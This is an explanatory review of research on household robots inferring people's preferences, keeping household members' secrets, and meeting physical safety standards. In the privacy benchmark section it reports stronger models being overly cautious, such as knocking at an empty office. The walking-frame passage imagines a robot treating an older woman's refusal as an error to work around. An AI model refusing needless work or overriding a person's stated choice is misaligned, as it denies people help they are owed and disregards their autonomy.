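The method failed when the vase stood far from the person's usual route but on the robot's. She had never needed to avoid the vase, so her behaviour had left no sign that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the algorithm treated her starting point as unknown, it included more possible routes, some of them past the vase, and the robot avoided it. That fix would not help with dangers nobody in the house has faced. For example, a robot could infer from a tidy bathroom where the mother likes her towels, but not what she would want after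 a fall if she has never had one.

The algorithm also has to assume how long the person has been acting. When it assumed too long a period, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at inferring tasks, because someone who picks only two apples over a long period seems not to want them much. The researchers supplied the features by hand and told the algorithm how the simulated world worked, which they call unrealistic assumptions. Inferring preferences is also harder in a shared home, because the person who tidies most leaves most of the evidence.

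A robot can learn more from changes to a home than from a snapshot of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Relational Chains for Robot-Centered Smart Home* (2014) proposed a robot that watches what people change by hand when they dislike the state of their home. The robot separately records how the home changes when nobody is there, so that it does not mistake a room cooling down for a choice. If the owner moves a pan from the cupboard where the robot put it to a lower shelf, she shows both what was wrong and what she wanted instead. The robot still has to guess why she moved it. She may keep all her pans there, or her mother may be unable to reach the cupboard.

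### Learning from a few demonstrations

People also reveal preferences by how they do chores. An order such as "prepare an apple" leaves open whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. *Inferring the Unspoken*, a paper by Xu, Yang and colleagues for the 2026 EMNLP conference on language processing, tested whether AI models could infer such details from someone's earlier behaviour.

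One study defined 290 household preferences in a simulator with 50 scenes and used two kinds in its main experiments. Placement preferences concern where things go and how to handle them, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge. Ordering preferences concern sequence, such as cleaning surfaces before putting anything on them. In each of 5,000 test cases, a model received three unlabelled demonstrations from various tasks and scenes, followed by an incomplete instruction in a new scene. The demonstrations showed several habits at once, so the model had to work out which one mattered for the new instruction.

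Some models took video as input, and others took a written record of the objects and actions, which is equivalent to perfect perception. The table shows how often the best overall model in each group identified the right preference.

| Model and input | Kind of preference | With three demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, written record | Placement | 92% | 82% |
| | Ordering | 78% | 19% |
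| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Placement | 63% | 32% |
| | Ordering | 52% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 identified 82% of the placement preferences without seeing the person do anything, so many of them were probably what most people would want. The model might score below 92% in a household with unusual habits. General knowledge was much less useful for predicting the order in which someone does things, and demonstrations made a large difference to those predictions. The video figures are more relevant to a home robot, which has to interpret what its cameras see.

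Xu and colleagues then measured how well the models planned by counting the steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn a model's plan into the correct one. For placement preferences, where the correct plan averaged about 16 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans needed 8.7 changes when it planned directly from the video, 4.3 when it first put the person's preference into words, and 0.2 when it was told the preference.

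Xu and colleagues conclude from such results that the models fail mainly at discovering preferences rather than at acting on them. That fits the placement tasks better than the ordering tasks, where the correct plans averaged about 36 steps. In the ordering tasks, Gemini's errors fell from 24.5 to 12.6 when it stated the preference first, but were still at 10.2 when it was given the preference. This suggests that most of the error remaining after Gemini stated the preference came from planning.

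Putting a preference into words seems to help because it removes details of the room. After demonstrations of someone washing fruit before cutting it, Gemini often skipped the washing when it planned directly from video. It included the washing much more often when it first wrote down that the person goes to the sink before using the knife. Even so, its accuracy on ordering preferences fell from 68% to 52% when it was tested in a different room from the demonstrations. The accuracy of GPT-5.5, which worked from written records, fell less, from 87% to 78%.

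All the demonstrations were simulated, and the researchers selected the relevant ones for the models. A home robot would have to find relevant demonstrations itself in months of recordings, which its household may not want it to keep. Real people are probably also less consistent than the simulated demonstrations; for example, someone may wash an apple for a guest but eat her own unwashed.

### Asking questions and keeping the answers

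Conversation can reveal preferences that nobody has yet had a reason to act on. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that asks a few questions and turns the answers into a short list of written rules. A language model then uses the rules whenever it chooses an action.

CLIPR starts with about ten sample requests, each with several acceptable responses but no indication of which one the person prefers. The language model looks for differences between the responses that might matter, such as whether a drink is hot or cold. It generates questions for the person about one difference at a time until it rates the answers as sufficient or reaches the question limit, and then writes the rules.

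After that, CLIPR monitors how often its choices are right. In the main tests, if accuracy in the latest batch fell more than one and a half standard deviations below its average so far, the language model assessed whether the rules might be at fault and, if so, chose a question to ask. CLIPR adopted a revised rule only if the revision did at least as well as the old rule on past decisions.

Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with eight alternatives on three sets of household tasks and averaged the results over four language models. The table shows how often some of the methods chose the preferred action. GATE also asks questions, but keeps the whole conversation instead of writing rules. CIPHER learns from the difference between what it did and what the person wanted, so it relies on corrections. Its figures are for the better of two versions.

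| Tasks | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER | No information about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | 83% | 64% | 73% | 50% |
| Putting objects away | 48% | 34% | 44% | 28% |
| Fetching items | 67% | 60% | 58% | 31% |

CLIPR did best of these on all three, and it needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. Its lead over CIPHER at putting objects away is small given how much results varied between models, and it still chose wrongly more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 simulated the people in these tests, answering from a fixed list of preferences that the researchers had written. The tests therefore show that CLIPR can recover a consistent set of preferences from someone who answers carefully, which may be harder with someone who gives vague answers.

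Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30. In kitchen situations similar to those the questions were based on, CLIPR chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 70% for GATE and 61% for CIPHER. In less familiar situations, CLIPR reached 87% and GATE 85%, a difference the researchers do not report as significant. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately, and participants found that CLIPR took less effort than the other two methods.

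A rule can go further than the answer it is based on. In a published excerpt, CLIPR asked one person whether they liked a drink *with a meal* to be cold or hot. They replied, "Cold, always," and the resulting rule was to always serve drinks cold, which would also apply to a cup of tea in the evening. The person had also asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, which became "after lunch" in the rule. Owners can at least read such rules and correct them, which is harder with numerical weights.

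The check on revised rules gives some protection against bad information. When a simulated person deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR accepted only 8 of 33 proposed revisions. But the check looks only at past decisions, so, like the Bayesian calculation, it can't distinguish between rules that differ only in situations that haven't yet occurred. If every recorded day has been ordinary, a change from "stay out except in an emergency" to "always stay out" would score equally well and pass. The check also depends on the person telling CLIPR after every decision whether it was right. The researchers simulated this feedback in the main tests. A real household would soon tire of giving it, and the robot might have to treat silence as approval.

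Hyk and Saisubramanian describe two methods from 2025 that track how sure the robot is, which a written rule does not record. MAPLE maintains probabilities over possible preferences, using concepts expressed in language, and GOOD maintains them over possible goals and updates them during a conversation. For example, a robot that is 60% sure the mother would want it to enter the bathroom after a fall should ask her about it soon, while one that is 99% sure does not need to ask. Hyk and Saisubramanian list uncertainty and more complicated conditional preferences as future work for CLIPR.

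### Assistance games

CLIPR asks questions because its designers programmed it to. In an *assistance game*, the human and robot share one reward function that only the human knows, so the robot may have reason to ask without being programmed to. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced this model to correct two flaws in simply copying a person's reward function.

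A robot that used inverse reinforcement learning to learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning, and then adopted her reward function as its own, would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot instead aims throughout to satisfy the human's preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people behave as if no robot were learning from them. An owner who makes her coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than one who also shows it where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate. The robot, in turn, would learn more by asking about any button it does not recognise.

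The game begins with a situation and a reward function. The human sees both, while the robot sees only the situation and has prior probabilities for possible reward functions. At each turn, both act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Both therefore benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, as long as this loses them less reward now than the robot's ignorance would lose them later.

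Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A woman makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of both. Suppose each staple is worth 0.51 to her and each paperclip 0.49 (invented values). If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this as a clear preference would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot could take this as a sign that she has no strong preference and make 50 of both, worth 50. This clearer signal would lose her 0.02 on her own turn but gain her 4.1 on the robot's.

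Working out the best strategies for both players is hard, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it is far easier than for cooperative games in general. The robot can choose the best action from the present situation and its current probabilities for the reward function, without remembering everything that has happened.

Their proof assumes that both players are perfectly rational and have coordinated in advance. Fisac and colleagues replaced the perfect human with a noisily rational one and tested the approach in a simulated kitchen. The human wants a particular meal but does not tell the robot which one. Either of them can chop, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one case, the human wants soup, while the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits on her second turn. Someone who wanted salad and knew the robot was watching would have added spinach,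 so the robot infers that she wants soup. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not infer this from the same actions.

With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right one 97% of the time when each took the other's reasoning into account, against 46% with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. These figures are for a fairly rational human, with a β of 0.2 in the formula above. When the human was much noisier, with a β of 1, the success rates fell to 29% and 24% respectively. The human was simulated using the same model that the robot used to interpret her, so the 97% shows how well the approach can work when the robot's model of the person is exactly right.

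A mistaken model of the person could be dangerous at the bathroom door, because a robot that draws conclusions from waiting will also draw them from silence. If it assumes that the mother would call out whenever she needed help, it will take silence after a thud as a sign that she is fine, even if she is silent because she has hit her head. Fisac and colleagues also point out that a human and a robot could settle on different conventions, such as pressing a red button to ask for a blue object. People tend to find the obvious convention, but a robot may not.

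*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that assistance games leave out important practical details. An efficient solution might be for the human to transmit her entire reward function at the start, leaving the robot nothing to learn. But people can't do this, and finding efficient ways for them to communicate what they want is a large part of the problem. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger cooking problems and again found an advantage over ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but still described value alignment in the real world as far off. Assistance games also underlie later theorems about when a robot should obey, though the basic version includes only one human.

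### Preferences and mistakes

Many mistakes do not average out over time, although the noisily rational model treats them as random. Suppose the mother sends the robot away every morning because she wrongly believes that its cameras broadcast to the internet. Every order raises the robot's estimate of the probability that she puts privacy first, although she might let it in if she knew the truth.

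Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot cannot separate a person's preferences from their mistakes, however much behaviour it observes, unless it makes further assumptions. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's habits, biases and false beliefs. The robot sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

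Suppose the robot knew what the mother would do in every situation, including emergencies. It could explain her behaviour by supposing that she wants privacy and is good at getting it, that she wants nothing and acts purely from habit, or that she wants the robot's company but always does the opposite of what would get it. Each explanation predicts all of her actions. For any reward function, some planner will produce the behaviour that the robot sees. If the robot saw enough emergencies, it would no longer be uncertain about them, but it still could not tell from her behaviour alone which explanation is right.

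A robot cannot identify a person's preferences just by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner (how she chooses actions) and the reward function (what she wants). They show that absurd explanations are among the simplest, because a program can build them directly from the behaviour. For example, a program that already contains her behaviour needs very little extra code to describe everything she does as exactly what she wants. An explanation that reverses both her planner and her wishes is also about as short as the true one.

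Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation would be longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail, such as how much she underestimates the danger of a wet floor and whether this gets worse when she is tired. This claim is less certain than the rest, a conjecture with supporting arguments, because nobody can define "sensible" precisely enough to prove it.

They conclude that a robot can't infer preferences from observation alone. It also needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational. They do not think this makes the problem hopeless, because people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. A few of them might be enough for a robot to learn the rest from data.

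In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases instead of choosing them in advance. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. A robot that assumed the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, assuming that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, or that the robot already knows what they want in some tasks.

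In simulations of people moving around a grid, learning a person's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes another approach and sets out to determine exactly which errors the standard models of human behaviour can contain before their conclusions become misleading. Some departures from rationality make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better.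 Similarly, if the mother climbs on a chair to reach a photograph album, she shows how much she wants it, provided the robot knows that she tends to underestimate the risk of climbing on chairs.

Asking people about their mistakes helps too, but the same argument applies to their answers, which are also behaviour. The robot has to assume that the answers are sincere and well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

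Designers of home robots can safely rule out absurd explanations, such as that the mother is trying to bring about the opposite of what she wants. It is harder to choose between plausible ones. Suppose she refuses to use a walking frame. She may value moving about freely more than she fears a fall, or she may underestimate how likely she is to fall. Her refusal fits both explanations, and would still fit both if she refused a hundred more times. If the designers assume that older people misjudge their own risks, the robot will treat her refusal as an error to work around, and nothing she does can prove them wrong. The robot could instead tell her how often she has stumbled this month and ask her again. If she still refuses, there is less reason to think she is making a mistake.

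## Privacy: what the robot may see, remember and tell

Privacy around a domestic robot depends on where it goes, what it senses there, what it keeps and whom it tells. A robot can tell the mother how often she has stumbled this month only if it has watched her walk and kept count. Her daughter might then ask for the count, the guest might overhear it, and the manufacturer might want the video behind it to train its next model.

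A robot may reveal private information to three groups, and a measure that protects against one may not protect against another. Other household members can ask the robot what it saw. Bystanders, such as guests, may hear things about the family, and the robot also records them, usually without asking their permission. The maker may receive recordings, and its remote operators may see the home live. If the robot stores everything on its own disk, the maker receives nothing, but the owner can still look through a month of recordings of her mother.

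### Contextual integrity and the teenager's secret

According to *contextual integrity*, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004 and developed in 2009, privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. This definition suits a home better than secrecy does, since people who live together tell one another a great deal. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, the condition under which the information is passed on.

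Suppose the teenager fails a mathematics exam, tells the robot about it and asks for practice questions. That evening the owner asks the robot what it and the teenager talked about. Telling the robot was part of an ordinary request for help. The privacy question concerns the flow of that information from the robot to the owner.

| Parameter | In this case | A change that could alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
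| Sender | The robot | The school, which parents expect to report results |
| Recipient | The owner, who is the teenager's parent | The guest, or a remote operator |
| Subject | The teenager | A friend who failed the same exam |
| Type of information | An exam result | Where the teenager left the house keys |
| Transmission principle | The teenager wanted help and did not mention secrecy | The teenager said "don't tell anyone", or the family has agreed that parents see all results |

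The school could tell the owner about the exam without breaching privacy, but the robot might breach a norm by passing on the same fact. A list of private and public facts can't represent that difference. It also matters whom the information is about, because much of what people say is about someone else. *IDP-Bench* (2026) extends contextual integrity to information about several people at once. If the teenager mentions that a friend also failed, the teenager's permission to repeat this does not count as the friend's permission.

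The theory shows where to look for a norm but does not supply one. Some families expect parents to learn a child's school results from any source, while others leave it to the child to tell them. Home robots are also too new to have settled norms. A robot should keep quiet if the family thinks of it as a diary, but a family that sees it as a nanny may expect it to report to a parent, as a nanny would to her employer.

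### What households ask for

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, put such questions to households rather than individuals. This is a different team from the one that surveyed Americans and Chinese. Thirty-six people from 15 American households, aged 3 to 67, came to a laboratory that resembled a living room and met Temi, a mobile robot with a touchscreen. A researcher in the room openly controlled it. The families marked on their own floor plans where a robot might go, discussed scenarios and designed features in response. In one scenario, a robot on its way to collect the rubbish hears a woman planning a surprise party.

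All the participants worried that a roaming robot would compromise their privacy at home, and almost all the households wanted to limit where or when it could move. But a robot parked outside a forbidden room can still pick up sound from inside. Most participants wanted a separate profile for each user. About half the households wanted to restrict how guests could interact with the robot, and several participants proposed a "guest mode". Almost all the households asked for physical controls such as lens covers and off switches. Several people said they believed their smart speakers had stopped listening only after unplugging them.

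One woman objected to the robot's mere presence, which she found "kind of weird when you want to be alone". This complaint is hard to explain with contextual integrity, because she could feel this way even if no information flowed anywhere. The dissertation *rethinking privacy in the age of social robots* (2024) argues that a machine raises a privacy concern whenever it gives someone who wants to be alone the impression that another person is in the room. A lens cover does not address this concern, so the robot has to leave.

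Two of the findings conflict in the teenager's case. Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend that no user be able to open another user's profile. But six of the eight households with children under 18 discussed parental controls, and parents of older children wanted to be able to review their children's interactions with the robot. If a parent can review the teenager's profile, it is still private from siblings and guests, but not from the parent, whom the teenager least wants to tell about the exam.

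The children in this study also spoke in front of their parents, and those in the workshop for parents and children that Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) describe in *Our business, not the robot's* seem to have done the same. Joint sessions suit research on how families negotiate, but they are a poor way to find out what teenagers would hide. Li, Zhang and colleagues' sample was also mostly white and well educated, and nobody in it had to live with the robot after the session.

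### A rule for what to repeat

In *CONFIDANT*, Tang, Sullivan and colleagues (2022) built a controller that decides how much of a conversation a robot may repeat. In their example, which resembles the teenager's case, a robot passing a bedroom overhears a girl planning to sneak out to a party, and that evening her father asks the robot whether it has seen her.

CONFIDANT describes a conversation by features such as its topic, its mood, where it took place, how many people were listening and how they were related. It also searches for phrases like "Don't tell anyone this", in which people state a transmission principle aloud. If–then rules assign the conversation a low, moderate or high level of control, and the robot shares less as the level rises. To obtain the rules, the researchers had 174 American adults judge a selection of 58 written scenarios, 42 of which came from film scripts. Rules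 built from 46 scenarios predicted the right level for 8 of the remaining 12, or 67%. Always guessing "moderate" would have been right for 27 of the full 58, or 47%. The rules are probably better than that, but 12 cases are too few to show by how much.

In a second study, 95 adults watched videos in which a small robot answered questions about conversations it had heard. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated its observance of privacy norms at 3.7 when it used CONFIDANT and 1.7 when it repeated everything. For trust, the ratings were 2.9 and 1.5, so even with CONFIDANT the rating was below the middle of the scale. Repeating everything is also a weak baseline. Tang and colleagues did not test a robot that never repeats anything, which would have been a stronger one for privacy.

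A controller like this can also reveal that there is a secret by refusing to answer. Suppose the teenager tells the robot a secret on one evening in ten. If the robot chats freely on the other nine and says "I'd rather not repeat that" only when there is a secret, a single refusal raises the owner's estimate of the chance of a secret from 10% to 100%. If the robot always answers "I don't pass on conversations", the estimate stays at 10%, but the robot can't tell her that the teenager would like pasta for dinner. Answering "nothing much" would hide the secret, but it would be a lie.

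### Whether current models notice

CONFIDANT works from transcripts and only has to decide what to say. A household robot can also violate someone's privacy through its physical actions, such as carrying a private box into a room where other people might see it.

In *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Li and Li (2025) tested 16 language models on scenes described in structured text. In one group of scenes, somebody hides an object, such as a surprise present, and the model then receives an order to move everything off the desk. When GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had three actions to choose from, it never chose the one that disturbed the hidden object. When it had to write its own plan, it disturbed or revealed the object in 78% of trials. Across all the models, this rate ranged from 71% to 98%, although the paper's summary gives a maximum of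 86%. GPT-5's plans completed practically none of the rest of the task, so those that left the object alone may simply have failed to do anything useful.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) then rebuilt the test with images, video and sound, and ran it on 12 models in *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* In a typical scene, a character hides her pill bottles and explains that she does not want the children to see them. Somebody unaware of this asks the robot to take everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The model has to pick only the two harmless actions out of three. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked exactly those two in 51% of cases, compared with 14% for random picks, and no model outside the Gemini family exceeded 30%. Gemini 3 Flash and one other strong model picked all three actions more than half the time. Replacing the sound with text made little difference,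 so the models were not failing because they misheard.

Privacy also scored low in RobotValues, but its scenes often left people's wishes unclear. Here a person had made her wish clear, and most models still followed the later order. Newer models may do better, and the history of Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores suggests that the failure varies between model families.

The models were also poor at choosing the most appropriate action as a social situation changed. The best of them agreed with human raters 65% of the time. Nine out of ten models chose to talk to a resident while delivering water, even when the resident was on the phone. Several stronger models were instead too cautious and chose to knock at an empty office. Only five raters set the correct answers, and all were university researchers familiar with American norms, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

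### Watching people to learn what they do not want watched

Wang and colleagues also asked models to find sensitive items, such as medical records, among ordinary clutter. From a distance, the models missed more of these items as the clutter grew. After up to three rounds of progressively closer views, most models found about 80% of them, however cluttered the scene. A robot may therefore have to look closely at a private document to recognize it as one it should not view.

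Learning someone's preferences raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a record of behaviour, so to learn what the mother wants to keep private, the robot would have to record her doing it. Being watched may also change what she does. Caine, Šabanović and Carter, in *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*, tested several monitoring technologies, including a camera and a stationary robot, and found that older adults altered their behaviour to protect their privacy. If the mother stops telephoning her sister from the sitting room because the robot is there, the robot may conclude that she prefers to telephone from her bedroom, when she is actually avoiding the robot.

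Caution does not solve the problem by itself, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot could spend the evening in the sitting room and learn when the mother likes her tea. This is worth 2 to her if she does not mind its company and costs her 10 if she does. If *p* is the probability that she minds, the expected value of watching is

2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2 − 12*p*,

which is positive only when *p* is below one in six. At *p* = 0.2 the robot stays out. But by staying out it gathers no evidence about whether she minds, so *p* is still 0.2 the next evening and it stays out again. It may do so for years, despite an 80% chance that she would have been glad of the tea. Now suppose that asking her costs 0.5 in annoyance and that she answers truthfully. The first evening is then worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1 on average, and later evenings need no question.

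With these numbers, asking is clearly the better choice, but it can also intrude. If the robot asks "May I look in the blue box?", the mother learns that it has noticed the box, and anyone else in earshot learns that the box exists. Her answers also add up to a list of rooms and drawers to avoid, which shows where she has things to hide. In the study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, several households considered it respectful for a robot to ask before entering a room. But one participant said that repeatedly having to tell it what not to collect would be "a little too much".

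Most participants in that study preferred to keep their data on the robot or on a server that the manufacturer could not access. The robot could still learn the household's habits, but the manufacturer could not use the data to train its general models. This could make those models considerably less capable, given how badly Figure's robots did in unfamiliar homes without pretraining on video of human activity. Local storage also does nothing to keep the data from relatives who live in the same home.

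A robot that senses less protects the user's privacy from everyone, because nobody can disclose what it never recorded. Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend motion sensors for routine operation, with cameras that switch on only after a spoken wake word. A motion sensor in the bathroom could show that the mother had stopped moving without showing her undressed. But it could not distinguish a fall from a long bath, and if she were unconscious, she could not say the wake word to switch on a camera. A robot relying on motion sensors would also never learn that she washes an apple before cutting it.

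The robot could also keep its conclusions and delete the evidence, so that a rule such as "knock and wait for an answer" replaces a month of video. This leaves less for others to find but makes the rule harder to correct later. CLIPR, for instance, tests a revised rule against past decisions, and a robot that has erased those decisions can't run that test or reconsider what it misread. Deleting the evidence is probably still worthwhile for bedrooms and bathrooms, since the mother can correct a short written rule herself. In the kitchen, where fewer people mind being recorded, the robot could reasonably keep more.

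### When one household member watches another

Some participants in Li, Zhang and colleagues' study worried more about the people they lived with than about the manufacturer. One woman asked how she would know whether another user had left the robot recording to listen later to what she did all day. In another household, a mother suggested sending the robot to her children's rooms to monitor them. Her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off, and the mother could picture the two of them taking turns switching it on and off.

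Monitoring that begins as care can become surveillance. The owner in the invented household has good reason to want to know whether her mother has fallen, but the same access would let her check when her mother went to bed, or who visited while the owner was at work. She could ask the robot without opening any recordings. Each question is harmless enough alone, so even a robot that refused orders to spy would have to notice the pattern. One participant in the study thought a robot that recognised faces could help a large family find someone who was missing, but a jealous husband could use the same function to follow his wife from room to room.

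In an abusive relationship, many protections fail because they assume that the person in charge of the robot means well. The participants suggested private profiles, alerts when another user opens the camera, and logs of who has looked at the data. An abuser who set up the robot may have given himself access to every profile, or may force his partner to tell him her password. A log helps her only if he can't delete it. She could close the lens cover, but he would see the picture go dark and might punish her. Sessions in which couples and families design features together are unlikely to bring out such fears, since a participant may be sitting beside the person she is afraid of.

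If everyone had the right to delete recordings of themselves, a woman planning to leave her husband could erase a video of herself packing. Her husband could also erase a video of him assaulting her, which she might need in court. Requiring the consent of everyone in a recording before it is deleted would stop him from erasing the assault on his own, but if he also appeared in the packing video, she would need his consent to erase it.

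A firmer protection is to take some powers away from the owner. The maker could ensure that nobody can watch through the cameras without a light and a sound in the room, and that no account can switch these off. This would make things harder for honest carers, since the daughter could no longer look in on her sleeping mother without risking waking her. For adults who can speak for themselves, that drawback seems worth accepting to make secret viewing difficult. The rule is less clearly right for someone with advanced dementia, because the sound might frighten her and she can't say whether she would rather go unwatched.

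### Breaking a confidence

Suppose the teenager's secret is that they have been taking pills at parties, and they ask the robot not to tell anyone. Should the robot tell the owner if she has not asked?

The danger may be serious, the owner can get medical help that the robot can't, and the robot may be the only one who knows. *User Expectations of Privacy in Robot Assisted Therapy* reports on 142 interviews in which either a robot or an adult asked children aged 8 to 17 about bullying. The children perceived the robots as offering significantly more social protection than the adults did. If that carries over to the home, children may tell a robot things they would tell no adult, and they would then get no help if the robot told no one.

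The same finding supports the opposite conclusion. Children who confide in a robot because it seems safe may stop once it reports them, and then nobody would know what is wrong. *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025) describes a similar worry about an AI tool that listens to medical appointments. Adolescents accepted the tool during a general check-up but were uncomfortable with it when the conversation turned to mental health, sex or drugs. One thought the tool could make it harder for teenagers to open up about drug use, especially those trying to stop. These are predictions about an imagined tool, but they concern the subjects on which a robot would be most likely to break a confidence.

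A robot will also misjudge some secrets. Suppose it hears 1,000, of which 5 reveal a grave danger (these numbers are also invented). It recognises 4 of the 5 and mistakes 2% of the harmless ones for dangerous. It therefore reports about 24 secrets to the owner, of which 20 are false alarms. Most parents would accept the false alarms if one of the four correct reports prevented an overdose, but the teenager might have stopped talking to the robot after the second report.

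Whom the robot tells can matter as much as whether it tells anyone. If the teenager says that the owner's new boyfriend hits them, telling the owner might help, or it might alert the boyfriend. If the owner hits them, a rule that sends every alarm to the owner would report the complaint to the person it is about.

Existing studies give little help with these cases. Tang and colleagues included scenarios in which someone breaks a confidence for the greater good, which they single out as depending on people's moral beliefs. They left out conversations about abuse, drugs and severe illness to avoid distressing participants. Shen and colleagues tested models on emergencies, such as a cry for help from a neighbouring flat, and the models they tabulate chose the right one of two actions at least 95% of the time. But they designed these scenes to make overriding privacy the right choice, so a high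 score does not show that a model would keep an ordinary secret.

The robot can do something between staying silent and telling the owner everything. It could urge the teenager to talk to an adult and ask which one they trust. If it goes to the owner, it could say only that the teenager needs her tonight, and leave the teenager to explain. It could also say, before it hears any secrets, that it will keep what people tell it unless it believes somebody is in serious danger. Disclosure then becomes part of the transmission principle, and the teenager confides knowing the terms. Some teenagers will then hold back their most dangerous secrets. That is a real loss, but promising complete secrecy would prevent it only until the robot first broke the promise.

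### Remote operators and the law

A remote operator is a stranger whom nobody in the house can see. The safeguards that 1X promises for Expert Mode (approved sessions, blurring, closed-off rooms and signal lights) mostly give control to the owner, although the operator also sees her mother, the teenager and the guest. Blurring people does not hide the letters on the hall table. *Privacy at Home* (2020) cites earlier research which found that telling people who was operating a robot mattered to their privacy concerns. The mother can see from the lights that somebody is operating the robot, but not who it is, and the guest won't know what the lights mean unless someone has explained the colours.

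American law has no coherent framework for such robots, according to the litigator writing on Mondaq, and their makers may have to comply with about 20 state privacy regimes. A federal rule requires verifiable parental consent before a company passively collects data from children under 13. Illinois requires informed written consent before biometric identifiers are collected, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a robot that scans every visitor's face. Some participants in Li, Zhang and colleagues' study wondered whether they would be responsible for what their robot did to guests. The litigator thinks homeowner's insurance might cover a visitor's injury but probably not a claim that the robot had collected the visitor's data without permission.

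These rules deal mainly with what companies collect. The federal children's rule relies on the parent's consent, so it does not protect a child from a parent who wants to listen in, and it does not cover teenagers. It also would not stop the owner from asking the robot how often her mother has stumbled.

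## Safety: recognising danger and deciding to intervene

A home robot that never bumps into anyone may still store bleach in a drinks bottle. Even if it handles the bleach correctly, it may fail to help someone lying on the bathroom floor. Engineers have detailed standards for preventing collisions, and researchers have begun to test whether AI models recognise dangers like the bleach. There is much less guidance on when a robot should step in to protect someone from a danger it did not cause.

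### Collisions, standards and the law

ISO 13482 is the international standard for the physical safety of robots that work closely with people outside industry and medicine. According to BSI, the British standards body, the 2014 edition was the first to set safety requirements for personal care robots. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard covers hazards to people, and where relevant to pets and property, when someone uses the robot as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. The second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial robots and bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact with people. In June 2026 it was a final draft awaiting approval.

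Machinery that reaches the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with a 2006 directive. Most of the newer Machinery Regulation applies from that date, and Baker McKenzie (2025) describes it as a response to risks from autonomous mobile machines and AI. Manufacturers must meet its essential health and safety requirements, including one, quoted by IBF Solutions, on control systems with evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the law, and a later act is to add technical obligations for high-risk AI. The Machinery Regulation has no harmonised AI standards yet. For now, the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP explains, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the EU's AI Act, but the essential requirements still apply in full.

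*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a preprint from a company that proposes its own certification scheme, still lists the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as the standard for personal care robots. The preprint points out that such standards test collision forces, emergency stops and limits on movement, but not whether a robot can handle an ambiguous instruction or recognise when it should decline to act. A robot could pass all of these tests whichever choice it made at the bathroom door.

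Current robots also fall short on physical safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites simulator tests in which robot policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but did something unsafe in 18–28% of attempts. For example, a robot can put a pot on the burner but hit something else on the way.

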